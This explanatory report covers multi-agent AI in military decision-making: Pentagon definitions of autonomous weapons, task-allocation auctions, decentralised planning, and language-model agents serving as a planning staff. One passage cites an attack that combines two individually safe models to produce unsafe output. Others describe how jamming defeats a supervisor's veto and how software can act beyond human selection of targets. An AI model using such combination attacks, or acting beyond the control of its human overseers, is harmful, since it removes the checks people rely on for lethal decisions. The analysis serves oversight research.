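# Multi-agent AI systems in military decision-making, under human guidance and on their own

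## What multi-agent military systems are, and what human control means

A multi-agent military system is a group of machines or computer programs, often with people among them, that divide a military task and whose choices affect one another. Armed forces build these systems to search, scout, carry supplies, plan operations and attack. Some work under a person who approves or corrects their decisions during the mission. Others choose among permitted actions on their own after a person switches them on. Many can work either way, and losing a radio link may be enough to switch them from one to the other.

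Suppose six uncrewed aircraft are searching a desert for a missing vehicle. Each has its own strip to cover, and one person at a ground station follows all six on a map. Halfway through, the link to the ground station fails. The aircraft can stop searching and either circle or fly home, which leaves part of the ground unsearched. They can each continue with the last plan they received, but if one then drops out with engine trouble, the rest of its strip goes unsearched. Or they can replan among themselves. If one drops out, the other five exchange messages, divide its strip and finish the search, but the person on the ground no longer knows which aircraft is where. Whoever designed the system chose among these options before take-off, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice about human control.

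DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported a trial close to this one. In its CODE programme, six RQ-23 Tigershark aircraft flew at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona alongside as many as 14 simulated ones. Over four runs, the test team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures, and the aircraft had to operate with communications down and no satellite positioning. Earlier systems that lost contact with their operator fell back on the last programmed mission, whereas the CODE aircraft shared information and adapted as a group. In a test series the year before, according to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*, the aircraft began under a supervising mission commander and, once the link failed, pursued the plan's intent "without live human direction". DARPA called the 2019 flights a success but gave no score and no comparison with the older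 behaviour, so the trial shows that the third option is possible but not how much better it is.

A wrong decision in a search wastes time, but if one of the aircraft is armed, the same failed link raises the question of whether the group may attack a target that no person has chosen.

### Agents, swarms and staffs of software

An agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. A small drone that steers round a tree is an agent, and so is a program that reads reports and drafts a plan. Several agents form a multi-agent system when their choices affect one another. In the desert search, for example, when one aircraft takes a strip, the others can skip it.

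A swarm is a multi-agent system of many vehicles that coordinate among themselves instead of relying on a separate pilot for each. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as needing a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to make the decision to attack. That takes three to six people for one drone attacking one target. Even a thousand drones flown this way would not be a swarm, because each would be controlled remotely by its own pilot. DARPA's six Tigersharks were few for a swarm, but they coordinated among themselves.

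One type of military multi-agent system is a group of vehicles. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* states the aim of having such a group work under one person's supervision.

A mixed team of people and machines is another kind of multi-agent system. The Ukrainian strike crew becomes one as its drones take over parts of the job, so that people and machines depend on each other's choices within the same task. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

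The remaining family consists entirely of software agents, which gather information, draft plans and recommend actions as a headquarters staff does. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced that his department was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or drafts options while a person formally decides. A language-model agent is an agent that uses a large language model to plan and to call on tools or other agents.

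Jamming a drone's radio can cut off human control, but a software staff in the same building as the commander doesn't depend on that link. Human control over it weakens because of the speed and volume of its output.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system, which acts unless that person steps in. A human out of the loop takes no part after the system is activated.

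To be on the loop, a person needs a working link, a display that shows what the machines are about to do, and enough time to stop them. Without the link, the supervisor is out of the loop, whatever the arrangement is officially called. Someone out of the loop may still have shaped much of what happens by choosing the mission, the area and the limits beforehand. Armies already guide human subordinates this way through the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and limits within which subordinates choose their own means.

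Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee much influence. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a request to approve a particular strike comes far too late. By then the software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and the person chooses from the remaining options. Yet approving every intermediate step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. They propose writing the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weightings on everything it does. They report no test of the idea, and an obvious drawback is that nobody can revise poorly suited constraints once the communications link is down. They also mention a human "near the loop", who moves between approving and supervising as circumstances require.

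### Why one label does not fit a whole system

Navigation, search, target selection and engagement are separate tasks, and the human role can differ in each. If the six aircraft carried weapons, they might steer themselves without human involvement, divide the search area while a supervisor watched and could overrule them, and wait for a person to choose any target. A missile might then guide itself to that target without further human involvement. The steering could fairly be called "autonomous" and the target selection "human in the loop", but neither term describes the whole system.

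Real weapons show the same mixture. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could correct their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact by themselves. The human role can also change during a mission. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes, an operator flew most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive.

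### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The United States defines its own terms in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further update, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The definitions below come from the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

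A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. A fire-and-forget missile is in this category. The classification depends on who selects the target, and the 2023 text limits how broad that selection may be. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called this the new text's most significant clarification in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition.

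An autonomous weapon system is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is also designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. These pairings are useful but imprecise, because the directive's glossary classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. "Autonomous" therefore covers both a ship's missile defences with an officer at the console and a munition that nobody can recall.

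One standard applies to all of them. Their design must leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The department does not fix what is appropriate. A US government white paper of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, explains that the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. Judgment in this sense does not mean manual control, only that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. (Meaningful human control, the rival phrase in international debate, is no more settled.)

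The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A Defense Department official claimed otherwise in a statement printed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true of what units do, but the directive does not require it.

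It does set out a review procedure and some limits. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from this review if they target equipment rather than people, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its communications link cannot get that input, so it can only end the engagement. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

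The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement. Some of its effect survives, because a weapon with any mode intended for autonomous operation no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption from senior review.

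### The 2026 criticism of the definitions

Just Security tests the definitions on a case much like the desert search. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the operator selected no longer exists. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, or what responsibility the commander bears if that hunt breaks the law of war. A swarm with a working link could request instructions, but without one it would act on whatever reading of "specific target group" its programmers had adopted.

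The same article describes weapons that fit more than one category. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Such a weapon could technically be autonomous but is semi-autonomous in use. The 2023 text partly answers this objection, because a weapon with an autonomous mode is subject to review even if units rarely use that mode. The objection still applies to weapons whose makers and users disagree about which modes they have.

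Bondar and Mande argue more broadly in the CSIS paper that the directive's test is about who selects and engages targets, but that people apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software that assigns the targets. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

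The 2023 directive already contains part of what they ask for. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that strikes a target chosen by a program, with no person selecting it, cannot be semi-autonomous. The case is harder if a program proposes 50 targets and a tired officer accepts them all, because formally a person selected every one. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it covers a planning program or an unarmed scout that finds targets for an armed partner. This gap is a particular problem for multi-agent systems because they spread selection and engagement over several machines.

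The urgency of the problem depends on what armies have fielded, and the CSIS paper contradicts itself on this. It states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the vehicle itself and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The case for covering targeting software does not depend on the claim about Russia. Just Security favours tightening the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

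### Contested environments

A contested environment is one in which an opponent jams, deceives or attacks the links, sensors and people that control depends on. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Spoofing supplies a false signal, for instance one that makes an aircraft compute the wrong position. A decoy is an object meant to look like something else to sensors. The Department of Defense counts all of these among the causes of weapon failure, along with cyber-attack, software errors and human error. It asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, rather than eliminate them, while still meeting the mission.

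Jamming is usually obvious to the operator because the screen freezes. The aircraft then follow whatever fallback their designers chose. Deception can leave the link intact and the operator in the loop, but approving actions based on false information. More autonomy helps when the link is lost, and CSIS says armies want it because most current drones crash or drift off course without a link. Autonomy alone does not help against a decoy, which can fool both machines and people.

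### What each kind of evidence can establish

The Yuma flights were a good trial, but under conditions far from those of war. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the team scaled down the virtual threats to match. Wartime reports describe real combat, but outsiders cannot tell from them which decisions were automated. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted with full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes this.

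| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | What follows from stated assumptions about agents, links and operators | Whether those assumptions hold in the field |
| Simulations | How designs compare over many runs under controlled conditions | How they behave in conditions the modeller left out |
| Experiments with people | How a display, a workload or a degree of automation changes measured performance and trust | How trained crews act when lives depend on it |
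| Field trials and exercises | That real hardware and software worked together on the day | Reliability against an opponent who adapts |
| Wartime use and accidents | That a use or failure occurred outside a test, and sometimes why | Usually, how often the system works, or which choices were the machine's |
| Official documents | What a government requires, permits or claims | What its units do |
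| Legal and ethical argument | Which duties apply, and who ought to answer for a breach | Whether a given system can meet them |

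## Formal models of how a group of machines divides its decisions

In the desert search, each aircraft had to be assigned its own strip of ground. Researchers call this problem task allocation. A version in which three aircraft each take one of three areas is small enough to solve by hand. Each number below is the value of sending that aircraft to that area, which might depend on the aircraft's camera, its fuel or its distance from the area.

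| Aircraft | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The six possible plans have totals from 13 to 21. The best sends A to area 2, B to area 1 and C to area 3. B gets area 1, even though A's 10 there is the highest number in the table, because A loses only 2 points by taking area 2 instead, while B would lose 5.

A computer holding all nine numbers finds the best plan immediately, but in the field the numbers start out on three different aircraft, and an opponent may be jamming the radio.

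### Central planning, distributed coordination and hierarchy

Under central planning, every aircraft reports to one planner, which works out the whole plan and sends back orders. Under distributed coordination, the aircraft exchange claims and each decides its own task, without a central planner. In a hierarchy, a top level divides the areas among groups, and each group divides its share among its members.

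With 12 aircraft, central planning takes 12 reports and 12 orders. If each aircraft sends its claims to all the others, one round takes 132 messages. If each sends them only to its neighbours, a round takes fewer messages, but information needs several rounds to reach the whole group. Three groups of four, each with a leader, need 36 messages inside the groups and 6 between the leaders.

The central planner can find the best plan, but it is also a single point of failure. Lott and Honary (2026) write in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* that such a design concentrates communication, computation and decision authority at one node. A hierarchy spreads that risk, but its plan can only be as good as the first split allows. If the top level gives area 3 to C and leaves areas 1 and 2 to A and B, the group can still reach a total of 21. If it gives area 1 to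 C, the total cannot exceed 16, whatever A and B do afterwards. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes one way to make the split, by sorting a swarm into geographical clusters and treating each as a smaller problem.

| Arrangement | Messages for 12 aircraft | Quality of the plan | When a member or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | 24 per plan, all through one point | The best, if the reports are accurate and recent | The planner reassigns a lost aircraft's work, but nobody replans if the planner itself fails |
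| Distributed coordination | Up to 132 per round | Usually short of the best | The others carry on, and may duplicate or miss work |
| Hierarchy | 42 per round, in three groups of four | Limited by the split between groups | A group that loses its leader loses touch with the rest, which carry on |

Some designs mix these categories. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that put a complete central planner on board every agent. The agents first agree on a common picture of the situation. Each then computes the whole plan for itself, and because all start from the same picture, they reach the same plan without negotiating it.

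If the aircraft have different information, their plans can conflict. Suppose A has one outdated figure, 5 instead of 9 for B in area 1. A's planner then calculates that A should go to area 1. B and C, which have the correct figure, go to areas 1 and 3, so no aircraft searches area 2 and the total falls from 21 to 14.

### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, proposed a method that avoids this clash. Each aircraft keeps a list showing, for every area, the highest bid it has heard of and which aircraft made it. The version for one task per aircraft works like this:

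1. Each aircraft without a task looks for areas where its own score beats the highest bid on its list. It bids that score on the most valuable of them.
2. The aircraft exchange lists with their neighbours and keep the higher bid for each area.
3. An aircraft that finds a higher bid on its area drops its claim and bids again.
4. The auction ends when the lists stop changing.

In the example, all three aircraft first bid on area 1, with bids of 10, 9 and 6. After they exchange bids, A keeps the area and the other two give it up. B and C then both bid on area 2, where C's 5 beats B's 4. B is left with area 3, worth 2, which brings the total to 17.

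That is 4 points short of the best plan, but the outdated figure that misled the onboard planners doesn't affect the auction, because B bids its own score and A's estimate of it isn't used. The onboard planners score 21 with perfect information and 14 with the one wrong number, while the auction scores 17 in both cases. Choi and colleagues likewise report that their method produces conflict-free assignments even when the aircraft have inconsistent information about the situation.

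According to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), the auction reaches the same result as a central "greedy" procedure, which always picks the pairing with the highest remaining score, and its total score is at least half the best possible. Each pairing the procedure picks rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, one with the same aircraft and one with the same area. Neither can score higher than the pairing just picked, or the procedure would have picked it first. The best plan's total score is therefore at most twice that of the greedy plan.

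In the example, the auction scores far above the guaranteed minimum of 10.5. In other cases, it comes closer to the minimum. If one aircraft scores 10 and 9 on two areas and another scores 9 and 0 on the same areas, the auction's plan scores 10, while swapping the assignments would score 18.

The guarantee holds only if the bids reach everyone, directly or through neighbours, and the scores are right, since half of a badly estimated optimum may be worth little. The more general version of the auction, which lets each aircraft build up an ordered bundle of tasks, also requires the scores to have diminishing marginal gain. This means that a task must not become more valuable to an aircraft because of tasks it already has. Searching a second riverbank might break this rule if the search is only useful once the same aircraft has covered the first.

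In the asynchronous version that Lott and Honary tested, an aircraft that loses one task in its bundle also gives up every task it added later, because it had scored those tasks on the assumption that it would do the lost one too.

Later work has improved parts of the method. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets* cites a decentralised algorithm for value functions with diminishing gains. It guarantees 63% of the optimum if extra tasks never reduce the total value, and 37% if they can. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier variant, which broadcasts only when certain events occur, needed 52% less communication for equivalent performance. Tasks that appear or change during a mission remain a main difficulty, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus*. This matters for military use because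 the opponent creates many of the tasks.

### A person's correction and a broken link

A person who can see the whole table can improve on the auction with one instruction. If that person assigns B to area 1 and leaves the rest to bidding, A takes area 2, C takes area 3, and the total is 21, which is the best possible.

A wrong instruction lowers the total. If the person assigns C to area 1, then A takes area 2 and B takes area 3, for a total of 16, which is less than the aircraft would have scored on their own. The auction's guarantee does not cover such an order. If C's score in area 1 had been 0 instead of 6, the total would have been 10, below the guaranteed minimum of 10.5. Guidance helps here only if the person notices how much each aircraft loses by taking its second choice, which the auction does not take into account.

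Suppose there is no instruction, and A loses contact with B and C before the bidding begins. A receives no rival bid and takes area 1. B and C receive nothing from A, so B also wins area 1 and C takes area 2. Two aircraft search area 1 and no aircraft searches area 3. If the second search of area 1 adds nothing, the total is 15. Neither A's list nor the list that B and C share shows a conflict, so nothing on board reveals the mistake.

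A person's correction may not prevent this. Suppose all three aircraft receive the order sending B to area 1, and A then loses contact. A takes area 2, and so does C, because area 2 is worth 5 for C and area 3 is worth only 4. Again, no aircraft searches area 3. If the person had sent the complete plan instead of the single correction, the total would have stayed at 21.

### How much lost messages cost

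Communication links can fail partially. Lott and Honary simulated four robots visiting ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid, using six allocation methods, 500 target layouts and 25 communication conditions. The methods included Choi and colleagues' single-task auction, an asynchronous bundle auction, and a matching method in which each robot solves the whole assignment for itself. They also included a genetic method, in which each robot keeps a population of complete team plans, improves them by recombination and mutation, and exchanges results with the others.

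Poor communication did little harm while the robots were moving. With 40% of messages lost at random, the longest route under the genetic method grew from 21.93 to 24.36 steps, about 11%. The matching method did nearly as well and sent the fewest messages of the six. Robots wasted some effort on targets that others had already visited. When the aim was to keep the longest route short, this happened about 1.4 times per mission under the genetic method and 1.7 under matching, averaged over the 24 conditions with impaired communication.

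They coped much worse when they had to agree on a full plan before setting off. With half the messages lost, the bundle auction found a complete, conflict-free plan in 35 of 100 attempts and kept it in only 9. The genetic method found such a plan in 5 attempts and kept it in 4. Matching succeeded every time, but this is weak evidence about its performance under jamming, because every robot began with the same correct information and the method sent no allocation messages that could be lost. Another method also succeeded every time, even though its messages could be lost. Each robot using it plans for itself and for the teammates whose behaviour it can predict, and the robots exchange their claims to settle conflicts.

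A team can therefore finish a job without ever having agreed how to divide it. In a search, this wastes some fuel. It is a bigger problem for a person who must approve the plan, because under heavy message loss there may be no settled plan to approve. If the robots carried weapons, a repeated visit could be a second attack. The simulation was also easier than a battlefield, because messages that prevented collisions always got through and no opponent chose when to jam communications.

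### Deciding with only part of the picture

The auction starts from given scores. It does not model what each aircraft can see or how one decision changes the next. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, covers both. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it by seven symbols, ⟨I, S, A⃗, T, R, Ω⃗, O⟩. In the search they mean the following:

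- **I** is the set of agents, here the three aircraft.
- **S** is the set of possible states of the world, such as where the missing vehicle and the aircraft really are.
- **A⃗** is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action per aircraft.
- **T** gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- **R** is the reward, a single number for the whole team that depends on the state and the joint action.
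- **Ω⃗** is the set of joint observations, each made up of what every aircraft sees.
- **O** gives the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state that follows.

A solution gives each aircraft a policy, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. An aircraft can base its choice on what the others have observed only if they have sent it that information.

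The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step an aircraft picks one of three areas and then observes either the vehicle or nothing. Over three steps, its policy must specify a choice for seven different histories (one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second). There are therefore 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies for one aircraft and about 10 billion combinations of policies for three aircraft. Over five steps, three aircraft have about 2 × 10⁴⁴ combinations.

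Some methods are faster than trying every combination, but none can avoid this growth in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) proved that the problem over a finite number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with very few agents. "Complete" means that it is as hard as any problem in that class, whose solutions can take exponentially long even to check. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the worst case, the time needed is most likely doubly exponential, an exponential of an exponential.

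If the aircraft could share every observation instantly and freely, they could act as one decision-maker. The problem would then reduce to its single-agent form, which is still hard but, according to *Policy Iteration*, significantly easier. Jamming therefore makes the planning problem harder as well as cutting off the supervisor.

The proof concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. A particular search may have enough structure to be solvable, and an approximate solution may be good enough. But a designer who uses an auction or a learned policy on a large problem usually cannot show how far the result falls short of the best possible solution.

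### Learning as a team and acting alone

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn policies by trial and error, normally in simulation. They try actions, receive rewards and adjust their policies towards the actions that brought higher rewards. A common arrangement combines central training with local execution. During training, a program called a critic has access to the whole simulated world, including what every aircraft observes and does, and estimates how good each situation is for the team. Each aircraft's policy uses only that aircraft's observations. After training, the designers discard the critic and load the policies onto the aircraft, which can then act without a central planner.

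Because the aircraft share one team reward, it is hard to tell which of them contributed to it. Suppose that in one training run A and B both go to area 1 and C goes to area 2. Area 1 counts only once, at A's 10, and C adds 5, so the team scores 15. If every aircraft learns from that 15, training reinforces B's choice as much as C's, even though B's trip added nothing to the score.

One remedy is to credit each aircraft with the difference between the team's score and what the score would have been without that aircraft. The team would score 5 points less without C, so C's credit is 5. A's credit is only 1, because B would still have searched area 1 for 9 points. B's credit is 0. If B moves to area 3, its credit rises to 2 and the team's score to 17. Other methods compare an aircraft's action with the other actions it could have taken, or learn to divide the team's value into a part for each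 aircraft.

Fair credit still doesn't guarantee the best plan, because the result can depend on the order in which the aircraft explore. Once B has moved to area 3, the team has the same plan as the auction produced, and any aircraft that then changes area alone lowers the total. Reaching the best plan, which scores 21, would require all three to change at once. If A had moved first instead, to area 2, the team would also have scored 17, but C's credit would have dropped to 0. C could then have moved to area 3 and completed the best plan.

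Another difficulty is that each aircraft learns while the others are changing, so a response that worked earlier in training may stop working. The finished policies also depend on what the simulation included. If the link to the supervisor never failed in training, the aircraft will not have learned what to do when it fails.

### Language-model agents as a planning staff

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic design for dividing a headquarters' planning work among software agents. A language model acts as an orchestrator. It receives a campaign objective from the commander, breaks it into parts and assigns them to subagents. In one scenario, one subagent works out supply needs, another models strike options and a third plans intelligence collection. The orchestrator combines their answers into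 courses of action. It also keeps its planning history between sessions and updates the options as the situation changes, without being asked.

This is a hierarchy, so its weak point is at the top. Its subagents often exchange summaries in ordinary language, which can leave out a date or an expression of doubt. The bids in the aircraft auction are harder to misunderstand because each is a number with a name attached.

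Suppose the collection subagent reports that a bridge was probably intact in a photograph from two days ago. The supply subagent routes its convoys over the bridge and lists the route as open. The orchestrator then presents the officer with a plan that intelligence and supply both appear to support, although both rely on the same old photograph. Richard and colleagues describe the general pattern as an error that gains authority from each agent that relays it. They cite research suggesting that whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

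Errors can also appear when every agent does its own work correctly. The supply plan, the strike option and the collection plan may each be sound but assume different timetables or troop positions. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal this. Human staffs catch some of these contradictions as they coordinate, and Richard and colleagues point out that these checks disappear when the orchestrator takes over coordination.

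An agent's memory can prolong a mistake. In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the situation at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It includes its earlier inferences without distinguishing them from observations, so the relieving officer cannot tell how much of the picture anyone has seen. Correcting the original entry may not be enough, because copies of it and conclusions drawn from it may already be in use elsewhere.

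The evidence for these problems is mostly indirect. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 published testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but they ran no tests of a military system and inferred most of the problems from how such agents work. Their strongest quantitative evidence is an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. The combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time. This shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, although the experiment involved a deliberate attack and no planning staff.

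One proposed remedy is to have a separate agent check each handover. Such an agent can catch a missing field or an impossible value, but it is much less likely to catch a well-formed statement that is false, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

### Where human guidance can enter

Richard and colleagues separate command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes them as events unfold. The distinction helps show what influence people lose when a communications link breaks. People can influence a group of machines at six points, and the influence they exert before the mission best survives a broken link.

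| Entry point | What the person does | What remains after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training feedback | Rewards or corrects behaviour before deployment | All of it, including its mistakes |
| Goals | Decides what counts as success | The last goal received, even if the commander's purpose has changed |
| Limits on area and time | Rules out places, hours or actions | The limits, as long as the machines can tell where they are and what time it is |
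| Choice among plans | Picks one of several options | The chosen plan, until events make it obsolete |
| Approval | Permits an action before it happens | Permissions already given, and no new ones |
| Veto | Stops an action that would otherwise go ahead | Nothing |

Approval and veto have opposite effects when the communication link fails, though they can look alike on a supervisor's screen because both present a person with a decision. A machine that needs approval has to stop if it receives no reply, while one that acts unless someone objects goes ahead. An opponent can therefore prevent a veto by jamming the link.

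Approvals may also remain in force after the facts behind them have changed. An expiry time would limit the damage. Time limits are more reliable than area limits because an onboard clock keeps running without outside help, whereas an aircraft that receives a false satellite signal can leave its permitted area while its navigation system shows it inside.

Even when a software staff never loses its link, officers may come to review its proposals less carefully. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent keeps proposing new assignments as units become available, so the number of decisions an officer must review depends on the software's output and not on how many the officer can handle. A rising approval rate is hard to interpret, because the proposals may be getting better or the officers may be paying less attention. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers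 reject a proposal and why. They also describe automatic checks that run just before a model's output becomes an action and block anything a written rule forbids. Such checks suit clear limits better than broad goals like "support the main effort", which are difficult to turn into rules that a program can test.

Another approach adjusts how much authority the machine has during the mission. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model it with the equation

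U̇ = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

Here U̇ is the rate at which the machine's authority changes, T is the operator's trust, S is how far the operator and the machine share the same understanding of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The three k's are weights. In this model, authority grows with trust and shared understanding and shrinks when the situation becomes volatile.

Maathuis and Cools simulated one hypothetical hour of strike planning, using assumed values throughout. They state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but this does not happen with their opening values. Their equation gives trust a weight of 0.45, shared awareness 0.35 and uncertainty 0.25. With trust starting at 0.40 and shared awareness at 0.25, authority would still rise slightly even if uncertainty jumped from 0.35 to 1, so trust or shared awareness has to fall before authority does. In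 their simulation, trust eventually collapsed and authority then dropped abruptly.

Authority taken away from a machine has to go to someone, but a person cannot use it over a group of aircraft that is out of contact. The aircraft's next actions then depend on the rule their designers gave them beforehand.

### Return, hold or continue

When aircraft lose their link, the usual options are to return to base, hold position until the link comes back, or continue within limits set in advance. Returning gives people back control of the aircraft soonest, but it leaves work undone, and an opponent who knows the rule can end the mission by jamming. Holding keeps the original plan available if the interruption is short, but it burns fuel and can leave the aircraft circling predictably within reach of whoever is jamming them. Continuing gets the most work done and gives the opponent the least reason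 to jam, but the aircraft may act on out-of-date instructions.

The choice also affects the aircraft still in contact with each other. Suppose the three aircraft have agreed on the best plan, worth 21, and A then falls silent on its way to area 2. B and C can keep to the plan, or they can assume A is gone and divide the areas between themselves. If they divide the areas, C moves to area 2, which is worth more to it than area 3.

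| | A is still searching | A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| B and C keep to the plan | 21 | 13 |
| B and C replan without A | 17 | 14 |

On these numbers, B and C should keep to the plan unless the chance that A is gone is above 80%. They would not have to guess if they knew A's fallback rule, so a simple rule that every member knows can work better than a clever one that only the silent aircraft knows. If A always returns when it loses contact, B and C can replan at once and get 14. If A always continues, its silence alone is no reason to change the plan, and they only have to consider whether it has crashed.

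One group can also have different rules for different tasks. Steering and collision avoidance have to continue whatever happens. A search can continue until a set time, after which the aircraft can return. Designers could let an armed group keep searching but bar it from attacking any target that a person had not already chosen, much as the Pentagon's 2012 directive required of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The aircraft would then return with a list of possible targets for a person to review, though some of the targets would have moved by then.

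## Formal models of one person supervising many machines

When the communications link works, the supervisor's attention limits human control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two aircraft need help at once, one must wait. Formal models estimate how many machines one person can supervise, how long a request for approval takes and how many errors a reviewer stops. All three depend on how much of each decision the designer leaves to the person.

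### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles for tasks such as searching and recovering objects. Their ten levels of automation became a standard scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later writers commonly use, the levels are roughly these:

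1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
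9. The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7. However, the scale measures several different things, since levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice and levels 7 to 9 differ in what it reports afterwards.

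*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, just as the human role can differ between steering and target selection. In the desert search, software could mark shapes that might be the missing vehicle and then choose an aircraft to take a closer look, subject to the supervisor's veto. If the software overlooks the vehicle during analysis, it will not propose sending an aircraft to it, and the supervisor's veto cannot correct the omission.

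More automation does not always improve the result. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found in an experiment that automating the last stage of the task helped people in normal conditions but made recovery harder when the automation failed. People and the computer did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

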